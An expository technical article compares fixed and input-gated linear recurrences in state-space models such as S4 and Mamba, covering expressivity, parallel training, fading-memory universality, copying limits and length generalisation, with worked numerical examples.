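# Fixed and Input-Gated Linear Recurrences: What Each Can Represent and How Each Generalises to Longer Inputs

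## Two kinds of linear recurrence

A sequence model is a program that reads a list of items in order, such as words, audio samples or sensor readings, and produces an output at each position. A recurrent model does this with a fixed amount of memory, a list of numbers called the state. It computes each new state from only the previous state and the current item. A separate function called the readout, often a small neural network, turns the state at each position into the output. The output can depend on earlier items only through the state, so the update rule largely determines what information about them is kept and for how long.

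In a linear recurrence the new state is a linear function of the old one plus a term from the current input. The fixed version is

h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t

where x_t is the item at step t as a list of numbers, h_t is the state after it, and A and B are matrices that stay the same at every step once training has set them. Control engineers call such a system linear time-invariant, or LTI. The input-gated version is

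h_t = A(x_t) h_(t-1) + B(x_t)

so that the current input picks the transition. The factor A(x_t) is the gate. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, the paper behind the best-known model of this kind, call it selective. The gated update is still linear in the state but not in the input, a point that Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models*, build their theory on: doubling every input changes the gates too, and so need not double the output.

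A state-space model (SSM) is a stack of several layers. Each layer runs a linear recurrence over the sequence, then applies a nonlinear map at each position. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) classifies the recurrences in S4 and RetNet as fixed, and those in Mamba, Griffin and gated linear attention (GLA) as gated.

### What a past token weighs

Substituting the update into itself, from a starting state of zero, gives the state as a sum over everything read so far:

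fixed: h_t = Σ_(j≤t) A^(t-j) B x_j

gated: h_t = Σ_(j≤t) A(x_t) A(x_(t-1)) ⋯ A(x_(j+1)) B(x_j)

In the fixed sum, the weight on token j is A raised to the number of steps since token j, so it depends on nothing else about the sequence. In the gated sum, the weight is the product of the gates of all the tokens after j, so it also depends on what those tokens are.

In this example, the state is a single number and the input tokens are 3, 1, 2 and 1. Only the 3 is worth keeping, and each token carries a flag that marks it as wanted or noise. The fixed recurrence multiplies the state by 0.9 and adds the token. The gated recurrence multiplies the state by a gate, which is 0 for wanted tokens and 1 for noise, and adds only the wanted tokens.

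| Token | Fixed state | Gate | Gated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (wanted) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 (noise) | 3.7 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 (noise) | 5.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 (noise) | 5.797 | 1 | 3 |

Of the final 5.797, only 3 × 0.9³ = 2.187 comes from the 3. No readout can recover it, because many other sequences also end at 5.797. After fifty noise tokens the weight on the 3 would be about 0.005. A factor of 1 would stop the fading, but then the noise piles up undiminished and the state ends at 7. (An earlier layer could blank out the noise, but a factor of 1 would still add the next wanted value to the 3 instead of replacing it.)

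In the gated column, the weight on the 3 is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and it would still be 1 after a thousand noise tokens. If a 7 flagged as wanted replaces the middle noise token, the gates after the 3 become 1, 0, 1. The weight on the 3 falls to 0, although the 3 is as far back as before, and the state ends at 7.

When the state has more than one number, the transition is a matrix. If the matrix is diagonal, each component evolves independently and is multiplied at each step by its own eigenvalue. The component fades if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, persists if it is 1, and grows without bound if it is above 1. A negative eigenvalue also flips the component's sign at each step, and a complex one rotates it. If the matrix is dense, the recurrence mixes the components.

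For a fixed recurrence the choice between diagonal and dense costs little in principle. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, the S4 paper, prove that a change of coordinates leaves the input-output behaviour intact, so any A that has a diagonal form can take it without loss. (Numerically it can be hopeless: for the matrix they wanted, the change of coordinates has entries of size up to 2^(4N/3) for a state of N numbers, which is why S4 keeps a small non-diagonal correction.)

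Gated recurrences are harder to diagonalise, because a single change of coordinates would have to make every A(x) diagonal, which is possible only if the matrices commute. Diagonal gates always commute, so shuffling the tokens between the 3 and the end of the sequence doesn't change the weight on the 3. Muca Cirone and colleagues prove that one diagonal gated recurrence can approximate strictly fewer functions than a dense one, but that stacking several diagonal ones makes up the difference. Mamba's transitions are diagonal. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and PD-SSM among the recent models with richer, non-diagonal transitions.

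### The update rules of S4 and Mamba

S4 starts from a differential equation, h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), and converts it to discrete steps of size Δ. Gu and colleagues use the bilinear rule, which gives the transition (I − ΔA/2)^(-1) (I + ΔA/2). For a one-dimensional state with A = −1 and Δ = 0.1, this is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.905, close to the factor in the example. A larger step makes the state decay faster, with a factor of 0.33 at Δ = 1. S4 learns Δ, A and B and applies the same values at every position.

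S4 can still remember long inputs. On Path-X, a benchmark in which the model reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and must judge whether a path joins two points, it reached 88% accuracy, while all earlier models had scored 50%, no better than random guessing. Its performance depends heavily on the starting value of A. In earlier work on a related model, replacing a random matrix with one derived for memorising a signal raised accuracy on handwritten digits, read pixel by pixel, from 60% to 98%.

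Mamba keeps the same equation and makes the step size a function of the input. The model computes a number z from the current token by a linear map, sets Δ(x) = log(1 + e^z), which is always positive, and uses the transition

A(x) = exp(Δ(x) A)

with a diagonal A whose entries are negative, so that every gate lies between 0 and 1. (This is the exact solution of the differential equation when the input stays constant over the step; for A = −1 and Δ = 0.1 it also gives 0.905.) The matrices that write into the state and read out of it depend on the input as well, but Gu and Dao regard Δ as the main source of the improvement.

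The simplest case shows why a step size acts as a gate. Let the state be one number, with A = −1 and B = 1. Then exp(−log(1 + e^z)) = 1/(1 + e^z). Call this 1 − g. The input term works out to g x_t, and the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

A large Δ resets the state and a small one preserves it. Δ = 5 leaves 0.7% of the old value, and Δ = 0.001 leaves 99.9%. The formula approaches the 0 and 1 used in the example but does not reach them exactly. The difference can matter over long inputs, since multiplying by 0.999 ten thousand times leaves less than 0.005% of anything stored at the start. If z is negative enough, however, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the factor to exactly 1, as it does at z = −20.

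Gating comes from the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, long before Mamba. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) gives a common variant, whose memory follows c_t = f_t c_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) z_t. This looks like the Mamba line above, but the LSTM computes f_t and z_t from its own previous state as well as the current input. The state thus multiplies a function of itself, so the recurrence is not linear.

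### Why linear recurrences train in parallel

During training the whole sequence is available at once, and a graphics processor wastes most of its capacity if it has to work through the positions one by one. Linear recurrences avoid this because two steps merge into one of the same form. Write a step as a pair (a, b), meaning "multiply the state by a, then add b". Doing (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) is the same as doing the single step

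(a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)

which is the rule that *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) gives for input-dependent steps. The merging is associative, so a processor may group the steps in any way that preserves their order. In the fixed example the four steps are (0.9, 3), (0.9, 1), (0.9, 2) and (0.9, 1). One processor merges the first two into (0.81, 3.7) while another merges the last two into (0.81, 2.8), and a second round merges the results into (0.6561, 5.797). The second entry is the final state from the table, after two rounds instead of four steps. The gated steps (0, 3), (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) merge just as easily, into (0, 3). *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) carries out the same calculation with matrices and shows how to obtain the intermediate states too. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, so 16,384 positions take about 14.

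Fixed recurrences can also be computed efficiently with the fast Fourier transform, because their weights depend only on distance and the whole output is therefore a convolution. This doesn't work with gating, so Mamba uses merging instead. Each merge multiplies two transition matrices. For a state of 256 numbers, that takes about 17 million multiplications if the matrices are dense, but only 256 if they are diagonal. Most gated models are diagonal more because of this difference than for any theoretical reason.

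A classical recurrent network computes h_t = σ(W h_(t-1) + U x_t), where σ is a nonlinear function. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) unrolls three steps of this recurrence into three nested applications of σ. No pair of numbers can summarise two such steps, so the states must be computed one after another.

Nonlinear recurrences can also be computed in parallel, with some restrictions. Danieli and colleagues treat all the states of a sequence as unknowns in one system of equations and solve it by Newton's method, which replaces the nonlinear recurrence with a linear approximation, solves that by merging, and repeats. Three repetitions were enough for their modified LSTM and GRU (a simpler gated relative). The method ran up to 665 times faster than step-by-step computation and let them train models with 7 billion parameters. It requires transitions with a simple structure,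 and it must converge quickly, which has to be checked for each new design. An earlier paper, *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017), made the network itself linear and trained this substitute for the LSTM five to ten times faster than the standard LSTM implementation.

### Automata, languages and precision

Much of the theory of what recurrences can represent uses finite automata. An automaton has a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) give the example of a light switch, whose states are on and off. The symbol 1 flips the switch and 0 leaves it alone. State tracking means working out the current state from the sequence of updates.

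An automaton with some states marked as accepting recognises a language, the set of strings that leave it in an accepting state. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular. The bit strings with an even number of 1s form a regular language, since they are the strings that return the switch to its starting state. The strings of a's followed by equally many b's do not, because a finite set of states cannot represent an unlimited count. Regular languages that can be recognised without counting modulo any number, such as the bit strings that end in 1, are called star-free.

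Every finite automaton can be written as an input-gated linear recurrence with dense transitions. The recurrence's state is a vector with a 1 at the automaton's current state and zeros elsewhere, and the matrix A(x) moves the 1 to the next state when the automaton reads symbol x. It is harder to determine what a recurrence with diagonal gates can represent.

The answers also depend on the arithmetic. Under fixed precision, each number has the same number of bits whatever the input length. A 16-bit whole number, for example, can count only to 65,535. A state built from such numbers has finitely many possible values, so the model is a finite automaton. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) finds that fixed-width SSMs stay within the regular languages, while unbounded precision lets them count. Log precision is between the two, with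 the number of bits growing with the logarithm of the input length. For an input of a million tokens, each number has 20 bits or a fixed multiple of that, which is enough to count every token.

These conventions are easy to confuse. Sarrof and colleagues use "finite precision" for numbers with a limited fractional part and an unlimited whole part, so their finite-precision models can count without limit. In some proofs recurrent networks are as powerful as any computer, and in others they are no stronger than automata. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) traces this long-standing conflict to such differences in arithmetic.

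### Weights that work at every length

A set of weights solves a task in the strict sense if it gives the right answer on inputs of every length, not just the training lengths. Suppose the task is to report whether a marked token has appeared. The recurrence multiplies a one-number state by a fixed factor at each token and adds 1 if the token is marked, and the readout outputs yes if the state is above a threshold. With a factor of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the answer is always right. With a factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.03, it is right for every string of up to 34 tokens. In a string of 35 tokens whose only marked token comes first, the state ends at 0.028, so the answer is wrong. If training uses strings of at most 32 tokens, both rules score perfectly, so training accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

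There are three separate questions. Expressivity is whether suitable weights exist. The universality theorems about linear recurrences concern only expressivity. Learnability is whether training finds those weights. Length generalisation is whether the trained model stays correct on inputs longer than any it was trained on.

*The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) shows that a model can be expressive enough for a task and still fail on longer inputs. Howe trained a small gated model with dense transitions to follow one of five objects through a series of shuffles, on sequences of length 32. A version whose transitions were too simple for the task reached an accuracy of only 0.28 even at length 32, which is a failure of expressivity. A version with rich enough transitions scored 1.00 at length 32 but 0.20 at length 512, no better than guessing among five positions. Howe built weights by hand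 that solve the task exactly for that version, but training that started from them moved away from the solution, and accuracy at length 512 fell to 0.23. The same model without its additive term B(x_t) scored 1.00 at both lengths. These results cover one single-layer architecture on small artificial tasks, and Howe does not claim that they extend further.

Diagonal models have a similar problem. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, construct a two-layer diagonal model that tracks shuffles of three objects over sequences of any length. Yet when they trained such models on sequences of up to 60 steps, none reached 90% accuracy at length 100 or beyond. When training started close to the known solution, the model worked on sequences at least four times longer than those in training. Their score does not show whether the failed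 runs never fitted the task or fitted it but failed beyond length 60, so it does not fully separate learnability from length generalisation.

Language modelling has no single right answer to check, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, computed separately at each position. They say that a model generalises if its perplexity at every position beyond the training length is no higher than the lowest value within that length. This is a modest requirement, because a model that used only the most recent text, up to its training length, would come close to meeting it.

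## Recovering the whole input from the state

A fixed recurrence applies the same weights whatever the tokens are, so it cannot choose which tokens to keep based on their content. It can, however, keep all of them and leave the selection to the readout, which must be nonlinear. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) proves that stacked linear recurrences without nonlinearities between them compute only a linear function of the input, however many layers there are.

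### Fading memory

Engineers studied which operators linear systems with nonlinear readouts can approximate long before anyone built language models from such systems. An operator is any rule that turns an input signal into an output signal. The early results held only over finite time intervals. Boyd and Chua (1985) removed this restriction in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series* by adding one assumption, fading memory.

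An operator N has fading memory if two inputs that are close in the recent past give close outputs now, even if they differed widely long ago. Formally, there is a weight w that decreases towards 0 with elapsed time, and for every input u and tolerance ε there is a δ such that, for every other input v,

sup_(s≤t) w(t − s) |u(s) − v(s)| < δ implies |Nu(t) − Nv(t)| < ε

Boyd and Chua prove that a stable fixed linear system with a polynomial readout can approximate any time-invariant operator of this kind, to any accuracy and for all time, provided the inputs have a common bound and, in continuous time, a bounded rate of change. An operator is time-invariant if delaying the input only delays the output. The linear part of the system is the differential equation that S4 starts from.

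Their proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which applies to compact sets, roughly those that finitely many small regions can cover. The set of bounded signals over infinite time is not compact, which had blocked earlier attempts. It becomes compact once the weight w shrinks all differences in the remote past. Ortega and Rossmannek (2024), in *Fading memory and the convolution theorem*, identify this as the main mathematical benefit of the assumption. The theorem then requires only a family of measurements, at least one of which differs between any two distinct input histories. The outputs of stable linear systems form such a family, so some polynomial in finitely many of these outputs comes within ε of the target.

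In discrete time the linear part can be almost trivial, because it need only hold the last M inputs. For M = 3 the state is

h_t = (x_t, x_(t-1), x_(t-2))

and a fixed matrix produces it by moving each entry down one place and dropping the last. Gonon and Ortega (2020), in *Fading memory echo state networks are universal*, use the same reduction: a fading-memory operator lies close to some continuous function of a finite number of recent inputs, and an ordinary neural network can fit that function. Other simple linear parts work too. *Universal discrete-time reservoir computers with stochastic inputs and linear readouts* (2017) allows only matrices that have some power equal to zero, and *Simple Cycle Reservoirs are Universal* (2023) arranges the state's components in a ring. Most of the work falls to the readout.

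None of these results determines how large M must be. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, point out that fading memory does not specify how fast a system forgets. Boyd and Chua call the size of the linear system "a harder question", and they knew of no general procedure for finding the approximation from measured inputs and outputs. They give the example of a detector that smooths a signal, squares it, averages the squares and takes the root. The detector applies a nonlinearity early, while the approximator applies its own last, so the approximation needs very many terms. Wu and Sepulchre (2026), in *A Scale-Space Theory of Memory*, think fading memory is too general a property to describe an efficient memory.

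The class is still large. Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026) prove in *State-space fading memory* that, for bounded inputs, a time-invariant nonlinear system has fading memory if the effect of its starting state dies away and similar inputs keep its states close. A linear recurrence with a suitable readout can therefore replace many nonlinear ones.

The operator that outputs the largest value so far does not belong to the class. Boyd and Chua give it a pulse that rises to 1 and returns to 0. The correct output is 0 before the pulse and 1 forever after. An approximator with fading memory outputs some constant c before the pulse and eventually returns to c. Since c cannot be within 0.5 of both 0 and 1, the worst-case error is at least 0.5. Holding a wanted 3 through any amount of noise, as the gated recurrence did in the earlier example, also violates the fading-memory condition, because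 replacing the 3 with a 7 would permanently change the correct output.

Fading memory is sufficient for a fixed recurrence to succeed, but not necessary. The earlier rule for spotting a marked token, which uses a factor of 1, gives the correct answer at every length even though its memory never fades.

### Solving for the inputs

Orvieto, De and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections*, fix a maximum length L instead of assuming fading memory. Their model is a single diagonal fixed recurrence followed by a one-hidden-layer network, with the same network applied at every position. They prove that it can approximate any sufficiently regular map from input sequences to output sequences, provided each output depends only on the inputs up to that point.

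The argument begins by solving for the inputs. In the earlier example, the fixed recurrence with factor 0.9 stood at 3.7 after the tokens 3 and 1, which does not determine them. A second component with factor 0.5 ends at 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5, and the two components together give two equations in two unknowns:

0.9 u₁ + u₂ = 3.7

0.5 u₁ + u₂ = 2.5

Subtracting gives 0.4 u₁ = 1.2, so u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 1. After a third token, 2, the components are 5.33 and 3.25, and these two values no longer determine the three inputs. A third component with factor −0.5 ends at 0.75 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.25. Subtracting this from the 0.5 component gives u₂ = 1, and the remaining two equations give u₁ = 3 and u₃ = 2.

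In general, k inputs reach a state of N numbers through a matrix V whose row for eigenvalue λ is

(λ^(k−1), …, λ², λ, 1)

V is a Vandermonde matrix. When N = k, its determinant is, up to sign, the product of all the differences between pairs of eigenvalues, so V is invertible whenever the eigenvalues are distinct. The inputs are still recoverable when N is larger than k. A neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so the readout can undo V and apply the required map in one step.

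The inverse of V is different at each position, but the readout is the same everywhere, so the readout needs the position as an input. Orvieto and colleagues supply the position using an extra state component of eigenvalue 1, which receives a 1 at every step and so counts the steps.

### Why the theorem stops at a finite length

If the state has two numbers and the input has three, some different inputs produce the same state. With factors 0.9 and 0.5, the inputs (3, 1, 2) and (4, −0.4, 2.45) both end at (5.33, 3.25), so no readout can separate them. For unstructured inputs, the state must therefore grow in proportion to the input length. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same growth in a nonlinear recurrence, where recovering every input exactly uses one slice of the state per time step.

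Recovering structured inputs takes fewer components. If every possible input is a combination of P fixed patterns, P components can be enough. This helps to explain why trained models do much better than the worst case. Orvieto and colleagues trained a recurrence with 128 components and a readout with 256 hidden units to imitate a nonlinear model of a protein signalling system over 2,048 steps, with smooth inputs. The error was 0.00166 in training and 0.0017 on new inputs.

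The readout also grows with the input length. In the worst case, the target is a different function at each of the L positions, and one network has to represent them all. The theorem requires a hidden layer of width proportional to L/ε².

Rounding errors make recovery harder, because recovery multiplies them. The table shows this for the tokens 3 and 1. Its last column gives the squared norm of the inverse of V, which is the factor by which recovery multiplies the theorem's bound on the width of the readout at a single position.

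| Eigenvalues | State after 3, 1 | Error in u₁ if the first component is off by 0.01 | Factor in the width bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.89 | 3.7 and 3.67 | 1 | about 36,000 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 3.7 and 2.5 | 0.025 | about 19 |
| 1 and −1 | 4 and −2 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Recovery is exact in all three rows if the arithmetic is exact. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) notes the same for a related Vandermonde matrix, whose rank stays the same when the values move closer together, though the matrix can become badly conditioned.

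### Complex eigenvalues and the Long Range Arena

The best row of the table uses 1 and −1, the only real numbers of magnitude 1. The powers of any third real eigenvalue must shrink or grow in magnitude. For real eigenvalues, the factor by which recovery can amplify errors grows exponentially with the number of components. Complex numbers of magnitude 1 form a circle. With N eigenvalues equally spaced around it, recovery amplifies errors by a factor of exactly 1, and the state is the discrete Fourier transform of the input.

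Orvieto and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel. They drew the eigenvalues at random from a ring in the complex plane and tried to rebuild each image from the final state alone. They recovered only the most recent pixels when the ring's inner radius was 0, but the whole image when it was 0.99. Training the recurrence and the decoder together improved the results further, and 256 components were then enough to rebuild images of 784 and 1,024 pixels almost perfectly. However, the eigenvalues of the best trained models were not exactly on the unit circle, and components that fade often worked better.

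S4 had achieved long memory differently, by starting from a matrix given by HiPPO, a 2020 framework that chooses A and B so that the state holds the coefficients of the best polynomial fit to the whole input so far. The fit is good for smooth signals and improves with more coefficients, but it is not guaranteed to be good for arbitrary tokens. Orvieto and colleagues show that random eigenvalues near the unit circle also allow reconstruction, though without HiPPO's precise error estimates, so a hand-picked matrix is not essential.

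The Long Range Arena, also from 2020, is a set of classification tasks on long sequences, of which Path-X is the hardest. S4 and its successors beat the transformer variants of the time by about 20 percentage points on average. A transformer keeps a record of every past token and uses it at each step, so its memory grows with the input. Later work, which Orvieto and colleagues discuss, found that transformers and simpler versions of S4 also score well on the benchmark after pretraining on a denoising task. Carefully chosen eigenvalues therefore matter most for models trained from scratch. Mamba is mostly trained to predict the next token of text, and it uses real eigenvalues.

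### Depth instead of width

An older claim is that stacked linear layers can simulate any recurrent network. It relies on depth. Take the nonlinear recurrence h_t = σ(w h_(t-1) + u x_t), starting from zero. The first layer outputs the guess σ(u x_t), which is correct only at position 1. Each further layer delays the previous guess by one step, which a fixed linear recurrence can do, and computes

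new guess at t = σ(w × (old guess at t − 1) + u x_t)

Each layer makes one more position exact, so L positions need L layers, and inputs of unlimited length need unlimited depth. However, if each state depends only weakly on the previous one, the recurrence has fading memory, the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, and a fixed depth is accurate enough at every length. A 2019 theorem by Hanson and Raginsky, as Orvieto and colleagues report it, covers any time-invariant causal operator, but its construction stacks a number of filters exponential in the length.

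Wang and Xue (2023), in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, reduced the depth to five layers. They start from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which writes any continuous function of d variables using only additions and functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ_(q=0..2d) Φ( Σ_(p=1..d) b_p φ(x_p + qa) + c_q )

Two layers approximate the inner function φ, one layer computes the weighted sum over positions, and two more approximate Φ. The number of hidden units again grows linearly with the input length. For time-invariant targets, Orvieto and colleagues give a second construction whose size does not explicitly depend on the length. It multiplies the outputs of several linear recurrences together, which they consider far from how people build SSMs.

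The same paper proves that memory in these models decays exponentially at any depth if every layer is stable and the nonlinear functions have bounded slopes. Wang and Xue measure memory by switching the input from 0 to 1 and tracking how fast the output is still changing t steps later. For a single linear layer, this rate equals the weight on an input t steps back. S4's special starting matrix slows the decay, but in their numerical tests it was still eventually exponential.

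The two halves of the paper are compatible because the decay can be arbitrarily slow. After 10,000 steps, a decay factor of 0.999 per step leaves almost nothing of an input, while a factor of 0.99999 leaves 90%. For any given length some stable model works, but if the task requires a memory that never fades, no single stable model works for all lengths.

### No fixed state can copy every string

The state needs one component per input when the inputs are arbitrary real numbers, but one component is enough in principle when the inputs are digit tokens. The recurrence h_t = 0.1 h_(t-1) + x_t turns 3, 1, 2 into 2.13, whose digits are the tokens in reverse order. Each token takes up one digit, and a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven.

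*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a bound for every model with a fixed-size state, gated or not. The model reads L random tokens from a vocabulary of size D, then a copy marker, and must reproduce the string. Its state at the marker determines everything it outputs afterwards. If the state can take |S| different values, the model can produce at most |S| different copies, while there are D^L equally likely strings. The chance of a correct copy is therefore at most |S|/D^L, whatever the update rule or the number of trained weights.

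A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the state can store at most a little over 2,000 tokens. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) extends this limit to recall with a tolerated error rate. It finds that gated linear attention and DeltaNet use their bits better than a plain linear transformer, but none can exceed the limit.

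In experiments, models fail long before they reach this limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained Mamba, an LSTM and several transformers to copy strings of up to 50 random letters until all of them did so perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly. Mamba and the LSTM had learned a rule that works only up to about 50 letters. They did not lack space, since 1,000 random letters carry only about 4,700 bits, which 150 numbers of 32 bits could hold.

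Pretrained language models showed a similar gap. A Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters copied natural text better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity. When the words were shuffled, that Mamba never copied a string of 300 tokens correctly. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the state's fixed size, since shuffled text is harder to compress. But 300 tokens carry at most about 4,700 bits, and they note that the large models have room for the text.

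Later work has therefore trained models specifically to copy. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) first trains single layers and freezes the state while they reproduce the string, so the copy can come only from what the state retained. Retrieval scaled similarly across the linear architectures it compared. The paper then fine-tunes a pretrained DeltaNet on passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. In this test the model receives the correct preceding tokens of the copy and can guess some of the next ones from them, so the paper also measures accuracy when the passage never appeared and counts only the difference as recall.

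### What this leaves for gating

For inputs up to a fixed maximum length, a wide enough fixed recurrence with a wide enough readout can approximate any regular map that a gated model computes. The copying bound applies to both fixed and gated recurrences. There are also approximation theorems for gated recurrences.

The theorems don't establish whether training finds the required weights, which is uncertain even when the target is itself a linear system. They also allow the memory required to grow with the length of the input. Another experiment by Jelassi and colleagues suggests when a gate could reduce that memory. The models had to find a given key in a text and output what followed it. When the key came after the text, Mamba and the LSTM failed beyond the training length of 30 tokens. When the key came first, they generalised perfectly, because they could store it and ignore everything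 that didn't match. Both models are gated and the experiment included no fixed recurrence, so it doesn't isolate the gate's contribution.

In the noisy sequence with one wanted token, each token is a value and a flag. For 1,000 such tokens, the general construction of Orvieto and colleagues stores all 2,000 numbers plus a counter, and its readout has to find the last flagged value among them. A fixed recurrence designed for the task might need fewer numbers. The gated recurrence stores one. At token 1,001 the general construction has more unknowns than equations, while the gated update works as before.

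## Continuing a linear system beyond the training length

The easiest way to test whether training finds suitable weights is to use data generated by a fixed linear recurrence, because some fixed model then matches the data exactly at every length. Researchers call the recurrence that generates the data the teacher and the model being trained the student. The student trains on sequences of k steps, and the question is whether it still agrees with the teacher at step k + 1 and beyond.

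Both systems are fixed recurrences whose readout is just a matrix C, so the output is y_t = C h_t. An input of 1 followed by zeros produces the impulse response

CB, CAB, CA²B, …

The values of a linear system's impulse response are the output's weights on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and more steps back, so they determine the output for every input sequence. If two systems' responses agree on their first k values, the systems produce the same outputs on every sequence of length k or less.

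### Three matching values and what follows them

Suppose the teacher halves its state at each step, adds the input and outputs the result. Its response to a single input of 1 is 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The student has three state components and trains on sequences of length 3. In *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022) construct a student whose state works like a ring, with each number moving on one place at every step and the last returning to the first. If inputs enter at the first place and the output weights are C = (1, 1/2, 1/4), the student's response matches the teacher's for three steps and then repeats those three values. Another student of the same size also matches the first three values, but its response then doubles at every step.

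| Response at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Ring student | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Growing student | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

All three systems give identical outputs on every sequence of up to three steps, so adding training sequences of length 3 would not distinguish them. On the four-step sequence 8, 0, 0, 0, the teacher's final output is 1, the ring's is 8 and the growing student's is 4.

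Kamber and Parhi (2026) prove in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* that this freedom is general. If the student's state is large enough to store the whole training sequence, then for any choice of eigenvalues (with complex ones in conjugate pairs), some student with those eigenvalues fits the training data as well as possible. The eigenvalues determine how that student behaves beyond the training length.

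Longer training sequences remove this freedom. The response of a system with d components obeys a linear recurrence of order d, so each value is a fixed linear combination of the d values before it. The difference between the responses of an r-component teacher and a d-component student obeys a recurrence of order r + d, so if the first r + d differences are zero, all later ones are too. In the example, a fourth response value would have ruled out both wrong students.

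The same argument gives a classical fact of control theory: 2r response values determine a system known to have order r, where the order is the smallest number of components that can produce the response. For order 1, the values 1 and 1/2 are enough, since their ratio is the factor. For order 2, suppose the response begins 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125. Each value is p times the one before it plus q times the one before that, so

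1.25 = 1.5p + 2q

1.125 = 1.25p + 1.5q

The solution is p = 1.5 and q = −0.5, so the next value must be 1.0625. Ho and Kálmán gave a standard method for recovering such systems in 1966. The method works because the engineer looks for a system of low order. A neural network usually has many more components than the data require, and the training loss does not penalise it for using more than it needs.

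### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. When many solutions fit equally well, the method and its starting point lead to some rather than others, a tendency called implicit bias. Cohen-Karlik and co-authors published two papers on this bias in 2022.

The earlier paper uses a teacher without memory, which outputs a positive multiple of the latest input, so its response is that multiple followed by zeros. If k is larger than d, every perfect fit extrapolates, as the counting argument above implies. If k is d or less, ring-like students fit perfectly but fail beyond the training length. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues assume that k is at least 3 and that training starts from symmetric weights, with A equal to its transpose and B equal to the transpose of C. They prove that if gradient descent converges to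 a perfect fit, the fit extrapolates.

The proof shows how little gradient descent has to do. Its updates preserve the symmetry. With symmetric weights, a rotation of the coordinates turns the response j steps after the impulse into

Σ u_i² λ_i^j

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues and the u_i are the weights after the rotation. A perfect fit makes this sum 0 at j = 2. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is, so each component has either a zero eigenvalue or a zero weight, and all later values vanish as well. The learned A is usually far from zero. The components that could remember simply have no effect on the output.

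A student that fits the training outputs almost perfectly can still have large errors on longer inputs. For example, a symmetric student with an extra component of eigenvalue 2 and squared weight 0.001 is off by at most 0.004 in the first three values of the impulse response, but by more than 1,000 twenty steps after the impulse.

*Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues, 2022) considers a teacher with a memory of r components. Its theorem requires d > k > 2r, symmetric transitions, and a teacher and a starting point that are both "balanced" (B is the transpose of C). It also assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited training data with uncorrelated inputs. If training reaches zero loss under these conditions, the student extrapolates, however large d is.

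Balance makes the squared weights non-negative, so after scaling they can serve as probabilities. The response values are then the moments of a random variable (the averages of its powers). In the example, the mean is 1/2 and the mean square is 1/4, so the variance is 1/4 − (1/2)² = 0. The variable must therefore always equal 1/2, and the response must continue with 1/8. No balanced student of any size can match the first three values and then differ. A student that matches only the first two values can differ later, since eigenvalues 0 and 1 with equal weight give 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. For larger r, the proof uses a 2011 theorem by Cohen and Yeredor that the first 2r moments determine a random variable with at most r possible values.

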